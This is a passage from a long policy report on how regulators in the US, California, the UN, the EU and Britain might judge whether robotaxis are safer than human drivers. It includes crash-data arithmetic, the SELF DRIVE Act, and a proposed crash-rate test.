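The numerator, the count of illegal passes, is also unreliable. Bus drivers are busy with children, and in Austin they reported none of the Waymo passes that cameras recorded. Morris, Kessler and Davis (2025) found in *Analysis of School Bus Stop-Arm Violation Reporting and Enforcement in Minnesota* that bus companies in the city of Bloomington filed about 30% of the state's reports, almost certainly because other places reported so few. Cameras are better but not infallible. In *Reducing Illegal Passing of Stopped School Buses*, Wright, Thomas and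 colleagues (2024) couldn't check the violations counted by cameras in two Pennsylvania cities because the company running the cameras released only totals.

A fair comparison is still possible, and in one respect it would be easier than comparing crashes, because a camera on a bus records Waymos and human drivers in the same way, whereas crash data come from companies for self-driving cars and from police for human drivers. Austin would need to count the vehicles that stopped as well as those that didn't. It should leave out cars queuing behind a stopped vehicle, since they have little chance to pass. Analysts would then compare Waymos with human drivers on the same routes at the same hours.

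The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. About 300 consecutive encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that a fleet's violation rate was below 1%, by the same arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths. Waymo must already have a good idea of its rate. Its safety board reviewed figures on human violations before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those figures.

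### Why people crash

The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey is the closest thing to an NTSB investigation for ordinary crashes. From 2005 to 2007, NHTSA sent researchers to more than 5,000 crash scenes, often while the vehicles were still there. They examined the road and the cars and interviewed drivers and witnesses. Unlike the NTSB, they used a statistical sample, so the results can represent a large class of crashes across the country.

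NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey is the source of the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, which promoters of self-driving cars have often repeated. For each crash, researchers identified a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to a driver in 94% of cases, and to a vehicle or the environment in about 2% each. In its summary, NHTSA warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

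The difference matters because most crashes have several causes. A driver who notices a stopped car too late may also be tired and driving a car with poor brakes on a badly lit road. The survey would record one critical reason, probably the driver's failure to notice the car in time, although better lighting or brakes might also have prevented the crash.

Automated cars can make the same kinds of errors as drivers, so it is also wrong to conclude that they would prevent 94% of crashes. The most common driver errors were failing to recognize a hazard (41%) and making a bad decision (33%). Uber's software made the first kind of error when it failed to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Waymo's made the second when it drove past school buses. In 2020 IIHS reanalysed the survey and estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes if they saw better than people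 and never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove the same way. To prevent most of the rest, they would have to choose safer speeds and manoeuvres than people do.

The survey could still serve as a model for a human baseline. Researchers could apply its method to a random sample of robotaxi crashes and compare how often each kind of failure occurred in those crashes and in crashes by human drivers. They would also need a new survey of human drivers, because cars, phones and roads have changed a great deal since 2007.

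### Rerunning fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one human driver at a time, avoid the NTSB's selection problem in another way. The researchers took every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 that they could reconstruct on roads where the company's cars operated, 72 in all, with these results:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | No change |
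|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who set off the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three crashes that didn't change, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

The first row is less impressive than it looks because many of the original drivers had been speeding, running red lights or driving drunk. A car that obeys the law and stays in its lane would avoid those crashes without any special skill. The second row is a harder test because the simulated car had to respond to someone else's mistake. But Waymo ran the test on its own software, and the other vehicles mostly followed their recorded paths instead of reacting to the simulated car.

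To complete the comparison, researchers would also have to simulate how a realistic human driver would have handled the crashes that self-driving cars have had, including Tempe and the Cruise dragging. Waymo has done this for the Santa Monica crash with its own model. Independent researchers could do it for more cases if they had the vehicle logs, and an NTSB docket is one of the few places where such data become public.

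## How the United States regulates without a crash-rate test

A company can put a self-driving car on American roads without showing the federal government that the car crashes less often than human drivers do. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can force a recall if a car later proves dangerous. States hold most of the power to decide whether a car may carry passengers without a driver.

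### Standards for equipment

Under a system Congress set up in 1966, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that each vehicle complies, and the agency tests a sample of vehicles afterwards. Unlike European authorities, it doesn't approve models before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags but not driving skill, because states license human drivers. Waymo's Jaguars have ordinary controls and could meet every standard even if their software drove badly.

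A maximum crash rate would fit poorly into this system. The law requires standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". In 1972 a federal appeals court held in a case brought by Chrysler that a compliance test must give the same result each time it is repeated under the same conditions. But two identical cars can have different numbers of crashes by chance. Manufacturers also have to certify a car before they sell it, when it has no crash record.

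Regulators can still use crash statistics to decide which standards are worth writing. Before NHTSA made electronic stability control compulsory, it used crash data to estimate how many lives the technology would save. The standard itself requires a car to stay stable during a set steering manoeuvre. Regulators could take the same approach to self-driving cars, using crash data to identify dangerous situations and a track test to check how the car handles them.

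### Defects and unreasonable risk

NHTSA's power over defects applies after a car is on the road. The law defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. The definition includes no numerical threshold for that risk and no comparison with human drivers.

In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use. A failure rate can therefore be evidence of a defect, but it covers a single fault rather than all of a fleet's crashes. A company can't excuse that fault by pointing to a good overall record. Waymo, for example, recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses, even though they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

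NHTSA once cited an overall crash rate in a defect case. When it closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017, it reported that the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed the steering feature. Quality Control Systems, a research firm, later obtained the data through a lawsuit and found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. This shows how easily missing mileage can reverse a result, but it doesn't show that the feature caused crashes.

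### Exemptions

A company whose car lacks ordinary controls may need an exemption from some standards. One legal ground is that the car's "overall safety level" at least equals that of cars that comply. On that ground, NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. This is probably the closest federal law comes to a comparative safety test, and a company could offer its crash record as evidence. But the comparison is with other vehicles, and the law sets no method for making it.

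In August 2025 NHTSA opened a separate exemption programme to American manufacturers. The programme had previously been limited to imported vehicles. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that Zoox had received the first exemption under the change, covering all its purpose-built vehicles then on public roads. In July Zoox also received what Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Outsiders couldn't have checked a statistical case for the exemption, because they don't have Zoox's mileage figures.

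NHTSA also wants to change the standards so that fewer companies need exemptions. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. These cars would still have to meet the same braking performance requirements. The agency also plans to change the rules for lights, windscreen wipers, defrosters and the gear-shift interlock, which currently assume a human driver. None of these changes would require a test of how well the software drives.

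### Federal proposals since 2025

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, which it has since withdrawn. Companies that joined would have given the agency more data and had independent assessors review their safety processes, in return for another route to exemptions. The programme would have made companies' evidence easier to check, but it set no crash rate for them to beat.

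Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025. Its priorities were the safety of cars already operating, fewer barriers to innovation, and commercial deployment. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on an update and interim guidance. In reply, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), called for better guidance on remote assistance and on robotaxis that emergency crews can't quickly move out of the way.

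NHTSA had already raised the second problem, interference with first responders, with developers. In July, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*, the Transportation Department urged them to fix it and said a car that can't safely interact with first responders endangers the public. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without adding to the crash rate.

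The agency is also developing rules on how self-driving cars behave. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". That goal favours repeatable tests over crash rates, which are always uncertain.

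Crash statistics could still have a role in the rules NHTSA is planning. According to the federal regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and test them. For each one, it would choose metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". For example, it could require a car to stop for school buses on a test track, then measure its violations per thousand encounters on the road. The first step, a notice asking for public comment, was due in October 2026, so any binding rule is probably years away. An industry consortium, funded in July 2026, is meant to support work on performance standards.

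According to its March report, NHTSA is studying simulation, tests that mix real and virtual objects, and "ground-truth" trip recorders, which are independent of the automated driving system. If these recorders also logged mileage and near misses, regulators would no longer have to rely solely on companies' own data.

### What California requires

California has the most developed state permit system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission.

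Under rules the DMV adopted in 2018, a company applying to deploy self-driving cars must describe where they can operate, carry $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. It must also report its test miles in each operating domain and describe any crash its test cars caused that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage. The DMV could calculate a crash rate from those figures, but its rules don't set a maximum rate or require a comparison with human drivers.

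In 2025, the DMV proposed adding requirements for a safety case and minimum test distances, including 50,000 miles for ordinary cars before a company could move to the next permit. That distance is much too short for a crash-rate test. At San Francisco's human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.34 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. A fleet with three times that crash rate would average about one, but would still have more than a one-in-three chance of having none.

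California can also suspend a permit if it decides that the cars aren't safe. It suspended Cruise's in 2023 because it concluded that the cars weren't safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It didn't base the suspension on Cruise's crash rate. Since July 2026, police in the state have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

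### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, would give the federal government more of this work. Representative Bob Latta introduced the bill on February 5, 2026, and a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 five days later to send it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. That vote is the last action recorded in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The subcommittee's chair, Gus Bilirakis, offered the latest published text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), to replace the original.

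Under the bill, a company could sell a self-driving car only if it had a safety case supporting its own conclusion that the automated driving system (ADS) "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". The original text required the case to show that the system would not present an unreasonable risk, according to Bill Sponsor. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case "for each ADS version", but companies would hand one over only on request.

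The bill would require the safety case to explain how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, how it obeys traffic laws, and what "acceptance criteria" the manufacturer has set for itself. One company could promise that its cars will crash less often than the average driver, another could compare its system with a model of an attentive driver, and a third could avoid human comparisons. The bill would not require NHTSA to approve the case or an independent assessor to review it.

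The substitute also makes it optional for companies to describe how they monitor cars in service and how they check software updates before release. Those descriptions would show whether a good crash record is likely to continue after an update.

Companies would report to the crash repository any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a police report, a towed vehicle or a collision with a vulnerable road user. They would have 30 days from the crash or 10 days from learning of it, whichever is later. These reports would replace the Standing General Order for self-driving cars, but the order would still cover driver assistance.

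The police-report trigger, which the original bill lacked, would help analysts match a fleet's crashes with police data. But some crashes would no longer appear in the federal file, probably including some damage-only crashes of the kind IIHS counted in its study. Companies could still ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, so the bill wouldn't necessarily stop them from redacting crash narratives.

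Each quarter, every company would report its "total miles traveled with the ADS engaged" and how many of those miles were in commercial service. This would fill the largest gap in the federal data and make it possible, for the first time, to calculate at least a rough crash rate for every company.

But the bill doesn't require companies to separate driverless miles from miles with a safety driver, or one city from another. Suppose a fleet has 10 injury crashes in 5 million miles, or 2 per million. By Waymo's benchmarks, that would be about the human rate in Phoenix but 70% below the human rate in San Francisco. A national total wouldn't show which comparison was right. The bill would also make data collected for the repository public, but it isn't clear whether that includes the mileage reports.

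The mileage requirement would expire five years after NHTSA issued the rule, unless the agency extended it by two years. The crash reports would continue, so analysts would again have crash counts but no mileage to compare them with. A company that drove 20 million miles a year would have reported only 100 million miles in those five years, too few to draw any conclusion about deaths.

**Limits on the states.** States couldn't ban the sale of a self-driving car whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, or make companies report the covered crashes to them. They would keep their powers over traffic laws, insurance, registration and congestion, and people could still sue under common law. The text doesn't mention state mileage reports, so California could perhaps keep collecting them. California's permits would be more vulnerable where they depend on how the car performs, and courts would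 probably have to decide how much of its permit system the state could keep.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and had almost no chance of passing before Congress ended. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House committee still had no bipartisan agreement in June. Its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large highway bill, but the full House never voted on that either. The advocacy group Transportation for America judged a vote unlikely before the new Congress begins in January (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Unfinished bills expire then, and Democrats take control of the House. Every Democrat on the subcommittee opposed SELF DRIVE. A new bill would also need new dates, because the September 30, 2026 deadline for the repository rule has passed.

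### Who supports the bill

Self-driving companies want one national set of rules. Jeff Farrah, who heads their trade association, praised the bill for "clear rules, strong safety standards", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Honda also supports a single national standard. Different state rules make expansion more expensive, and a company shouldn't have to prove the same thing separately to each state.

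In January testimony on a draft of the bill, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the draft's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" (Brooks, 2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the bill "deeply flawed", and the National Governors Association raised concerns about state powers.

The critics have the better argument on timing. The bill would limit the states as soon as a company had written a safety case, even though there is no federal driving test and NHTSA might not have read the safety case. Industry's argument would be stronger if federal performance rules came first.

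IIHS has focused on the data. The bill would provide part of what IIHS requested from NHTSA in April, namely quarterly national mileage and less duplication, but IIHS would still need mileage by location to repeat its own study for other companies.

### Designing a crash-rate test

The highway bill came closer to requiring a human benchmark, though only for trucks. According to Peters and colleagues, it would have required a safety case showing that a self-driving truck "performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle". To turn that phrase into a test for robotaxis, a regulator would have to decide which outcome to measure, what to compare it against, the minimum distance to require and how to treat new software.

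Deaths are too rare to be the main measure in a crash-rate test. A sensible test might use injury crashes, corrected for underreporting, and check the result against airbag deployments. It would also need a separate limit on injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, because a car can seriously injure them without setting off an airbag.

The human benchmark would have to be local. NHTSA or a state could publish human crash rates for each city every year and weight them by the fleet's mileage there, so that companies didn't calculate their own benchmarks. The regulator would also have to decide whether matching the average driver is enough. Goodall's "model driving" would be a stricter benchmark, with a crash rate about a third lower than the average driver's.

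Suppose the test requires 95% confidence that a fleet has fewer injury crashes than the average driver, and the benchmark is Waymo's 3.77 per million miles. This table shows how many injury crashes the fleet could have and how likely it would be to pass:

| Miles driven | Crashes expected of human drivers | Most the fleet could have | Chance of passing if 20% safer | If 50% safer | If 80% safer |
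|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.8 | 0 | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| 5 million | 19 | 11 | 18% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 20 million | 75 | 60 | 52% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Five million miles would be a reasonable minimum for a fleet that is much safer than people, but a modestly safer fleet would usually fail. With the stricter comparator, a fleet could have at most 6 injury crashes over that distance and still pass, instead of 11. To pass on serious injuries, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

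A company can't collect these miles before release, so the regulator would have to let it operate on a small scale first and stop it if the early results were bad. If the regulator suspended any fleet with eight or more injury crashes in its first million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 4% chance of suspension, and one twice as dangerous would have a 48% chance. Because the rule would miss about half of the more dangerous fleets at that stage, the regulator would have to keep checking as the miles accumulated.

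Software updates would complicate a crash-rate test. If the mile count restarted with every release, the test would favour the largest company and discourage small companies from releasing fixes. Waymo could drive 5 million miles in about ten days, while Tesla's driverless taxis had only just passed one million in total by September. If old miles counted forever, a company could keep its pass after an update had made its cars worse.

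Regulators could compromise by counting only the past year's miles and requiring behaviour tests before each major release, to catch faults like the one with school buses. They would have to define a major release, which the SELF DRIVE Act's phrase "each ADS version" doesn't do.

A crash-rate test would work better as a condition of a permit or exemption than as a federal equipment standard. A regulator could let a robotaxi company add cars as its record grew and require it to submit audited mileage. The test would be harder to apply to cars sold to private owners, because the manufacturer couldn't withdraw them as easily if the fleet later failed it.

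## How the United Nations, European Union and Britain define safe enough

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and South Korea need government approval before selling a new model, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars. Approval authorities usually have to decide on a self-driving car before it has carried the public, so they can't wait for its crash record. The United Nations, the European Union and Britain all ask for a comparison with human driving, but they largely let manufacturers choose the method.

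### Two UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two sets of rules because countries belong to two separate agreements on vehicle standards.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets approval in one can sell the same vehicle in the others.

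Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It works as a template. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start a process to adopt all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. Members may also set stricter rules. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

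After WP.29's vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the 1958 agreement's members of No. 185 on July 30. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would do so in about a month. Members can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from the start.

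### What a manufacturer has to show

Both rules cover Level 3 systems and above, but not driver assistance. They rely more on a company's safety processes, its safety case and later monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, as a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told WP.29 in March. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

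The first requirement is that the company run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from initial design until the last car is retired. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. After the death in Tempe, the NTSB found that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly. No crash rate had revealed the problem, but an audit of this kind might have caught it.

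The manufacturer then tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It must show that its simulator is credible and identify where the results stop matching reality. The draft rules even covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulation tools, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) called extremely prescriptive in comments to NHTSA. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they find the evidence unconvincing.

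All of this goes into a safety case, which must contain an argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A government approval authority reviews the safety case under No. 185. Under the global regulation, a country may designate an assessor to review it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

After release, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain. The cars also need a recorder that stores what the system was doing.

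These reports could eventually give other countries a crash file similar to the American one, but it may have the same faults. The Alliance pointed out that the draft required a report when someone received "medical attention", which could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. The draft also required a report when a vehicle was towed, which is a poor sign of severity for robotaxis. Analysts would have to filter out such cases before comparing the reports with police data.

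### The competent and careful driver

The central requirement, which the Alliance quotes from the draft, is that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Neither rule expresses this level as a crash rate. No. 185 presents it as a "general concept", according to the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

WP.29's experts are writing guidance on what the phrase means in practice. The guidance was still a draft in September 2026, and WP.29 may vote on it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). In May 2026, Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they define and apply the standard, taking account of national differences (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). A related proposal adds that no single approach is presumed better and that companies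 may combine several (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

The proposals include two kinds of approach. One tests whether the car does at least as well as a reference driver, such as Waymo's model of an attentive person, in the same situation. The other checks the car against a list of what good drivers do. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a version of the second approach for automated lane keeping. In that version, a competent and careful driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

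The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same crash. Waymo's claim that its model driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at a higher speed is a reference-driver argument. In a behaviour-based assessment, an authority would also consider whether the car should have approached more slowly. An authority that accepted only reference-driver evidence might never consider that question.

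Crash statistics can help in either approach, but under the proposed guidance manufacturers should select, process and interpret data on driver populations appropriately, partly because the data include drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall's "model" drivers crashed about a third less often than average. A fleet with 20% fewer crashes than average could therefore be safer than the traffic around it but less safe than a competent and careful driver.

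A manufacturer could also submit its crash record from another country. Waymo's record would be strong evidence that its cars avoid injuries, but an authority in Oslo or Tokyo would still have to decide how well a record from Phoenix applies to its own streets. A newcomer without such a record could rely on results from simulation and track tests. The rules don't specify how an authority should weigh these results against a crash record.

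The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation but objected that the human standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". It wants NHTSA to develop measurable tests based on particular traffic scenarios. The lack of criteria is a serious problem in a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, since a company can't certify that it meets a standard with no objective criteria. It matters less where an authority examines each case, but two authorities could still reach different decisions on the same evidence.

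The draft also included a much stricter requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Almost any large fleet would fail this requirement if it were read literally, probably including Waymo's, whose cars may have been the main contributor in up to ten of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. The Alliance sensibly suggests that American regulators replace the absolute ban with a test of unreasonable risk.

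### The European Union's number

The EU's own rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), comes closer to setting a numerical limit. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as more risk, for occupants and other road users together, than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Under this definition, a vehicle that only matches human drivers would not pose unreasonable risk, so the standard is slightly weaker than a positive risk balance.

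Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but they must take account of any available accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable.

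The limit appears to remain in place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) amends some definitions and assessment rules and adds an annex on automated parking, but it doesn't change the annex that contains the footnote.

To compare the limit with the usual death rates, an analyst has to assume an average speed:

deaths per 100 million miles = 10⁻⁷ × 100,000,000 ÷ speed = 10 ÷ speed in miles per hour

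| Average speed, including stops | EU limit, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the 2025 US rate of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.00 | 9% lower |
| 15 mph | 0.67 | 39% lower |
| 25 mph | 0.40 | 64% lower |
| 40 mph | 0.25 | 77% lower |

At 25 miles per hour, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed for their imaginary test fleet, the limit is stricter than the 2025 human death rate in every American state, even Rhode Island's 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles. But many European countries have much lower death rates than the United States. Where the human rate is 0.5, the limit is 20% stricter than human driving at 25 miles per hour and a third more lenient at 15.

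An hourly limit also favours slow vehicles. It allows a shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour two and a half times as many deaths per mile as a taxi that averages 25, and it counts time spent waiting at traffic lights as safe operation. A limit per mile would avoid this but would be harder to apply across cars, buses and trucks.

Nobody could prove compliance from a driving record before release. A fleet with no deaths would need to drive for 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, to show with 95% confidence that it was below the limit. The EU lets manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under its small-series scheme, and the March amendment lifts that cap only for automated parking. If 1,500 cars each drove 52,000 miles a year, the rate for Waymo's cars in late 2025, they would take almost ten years to cover that distance.

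Even Waymo's American record doesn't show whether its cars meet the EU limit. At 25 miles per hour, its 271.3 million miles would take about 10.9 million hours, over which the limit allows 1.1 deaths. Waymo had two fatal crashes. A fleet exactly at the limit would have two or more deaths about 30% of the time, so the record is compatible with a rate somewhat below the limit or well above it. The EU number is therefore mainly a target for engineers, who divide it among possible failures and use simulation and tests to argue that the total stays below it.

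The regulation also has physical requirements that an authority can test directly. For example, if another vehicle cuts in front of a car whose passengers are wearing seat belts, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above:

speed difference ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.15

The speed difference is in metres per second and the answer is in seconds. The 6 is the deceleration in metres per second squared, the 0.1 is the delay in seconds before braking starts, and the 0.15 allows time for the brakes to reach full force. With a speed difference of 19 miles per hour, or 8.3 metres per second, the threshold is 0.94 seconds. A driver who took 1.15 seconds to start braking, like one of the UN model drivers that Olleja and colleagues tested, would need about two seconds. In this situation the EU requires the machine to do much better than a person, provided that the other vehicle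 was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour (about 12 miles per hour) before impact. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica slowed from 17 miles per hour to less than 6, a reduction of more than 11, so the car may have narrowly met or missed this requirement.

The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management and runs its own tests. After approval, the manufacturer stays responsible for safety and must report on it. The car's recorder must log the software version with each event. If authorities shared that information and the cars' mileage with researchers, it would help them check whether an update had made the cars less safe.

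### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024 (CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with them than without them. The first aim depends on how well the cars drive, while the second also depends on which trips they replace, because it covers the whole country's roads.

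The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on how much. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it was too low for a machine, and others doubted that cars could meet it.

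A car needs type approval and then authorization before it can drive itself on British roads. Type approval checks the vehicle and its technical safety, and the government expects to use No. 185 for this if it comes into force. The transport secretary then authorizes the car if it can drive "safely and legally" without a human monitoring it. In deciding this, the secretary must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles.

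In June 2026 the UK government published a draft statement of ten safety principles for automated vehicles. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, dealing safely with emergency services and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The consultation closed in September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 (UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026)).

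The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against one. It reasoned that early fleets would be too small to produce significant results, that crash rates vary by type of road, and that some police forces have had trouble collecting their data. Collision figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorize a car.

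The last reason is the strongest. Whether the claim about small fleets holds depends on the outcome measured and on how safe the cars are. Suppose 100 cars each drove 52,000 miles a year in a city where people had injury crashes as often as in Waymo's benchmark. If the cars had 80% fewer, the fleet would probably drive far enough to show an improvement within about four months. For serious injuries, it would take almost six years. A numerical test would therefore be unworkable before authorization but might become workable soon afterwards.

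The government relies on behaviour instead. Its driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for human learners. The government reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. That is plausible but not certain. A human driving test assumes ordinary human abilities, such as noticing that someone is trapped under the car, which Cruise's taxi could not do. Examiners would need to look for mistakes that no human learner would make.

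If a company compares its cars with people, the draft requires data that represent similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's American benchmarks would not meet this requirement, and a British company would struggle too, because it would need mileage for such drivers alone. A modelled driver might be the only practical choice, at least until researchers put cameras in enough British cars.

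Statistics still matter after release, because the transport secretary must publish an annual report on how the self-driving fleet is performing, including whether the Act's two aims are being met. The second aim will probably become harder to meet over time. The government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035 than in 2022 to 2024. If human drivers achieved that with no change in traffic, a fleet that now has 80% fewer serious casualties per mile than human drivers would have only 43% fewer in 2035, unless it also improved.

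The Act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. They try to establish what happened and how to reduce the risk of it happening again, but they do not assign blame or legal liability. Companies and witnesses may be more candid with them than with investigators who could penalize them. For a new fleet with few crashes, these investigations may be more informative than the first annual reports.

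Some pilot services can start before the full system is ready. In April 2026 the government laid regulations before Parliament for a scheme to permit automated passenger services (UK Parliament's *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (2026)). The pilots could supply some of the British mileage the government says it lacks, if the government requires operators to report their miles in a usable form.

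### China

China helped to develop the global regulation but is not obliged to adopt it. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds detailed provisions to fit China's own system. This suggests that China will use the same basic elements, including a safety case and monitoring after release, but may leave less to the manufacturer's judgement than No. 185 does. The added detail could make decisions more consistent, but it might not include a human crash rate.

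### Who has to prove what

The table compares the main systems outside China with the American one:

| | Who decides before release | Human comparison | Evidence before release | Evidence after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority | Competent and careful driver | Audits, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Incident reports and annual data from the manufacturer |
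| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Manual driving in comparable services | Similar evidence, set traffic scenarios and an indicative death rate | Reports from the manufacturer |
| Britain | Approval authority, then the transport secretary | Careful and competent driver | Type approval and behaviour judged against safety principles | Annual government report and independent investigations |
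| United States, federal rules | Manufacturer certifies its own car | None | Compliance with equipment standards | Crash reports and defect investigations |

In the first three systems, the company has to make its case to an authority before release. None of the four requires the company to use its crash record to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

Mutual recognition may make the vague human standard harder to manage. Under No. 185, a manufacturer could get approval in one country using a reference driver suited to its wide, orderly roads, then sell the car in another with narrow streets full of cyclists. Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers should account for national differences, but the authority that grants the approval judges whether they have done so. Britain's separate authorization allows a second check of how the car handles British roads. A country without such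 a step would rely more on the first authority's judgement and on crash data available only once the cars are on its roads.
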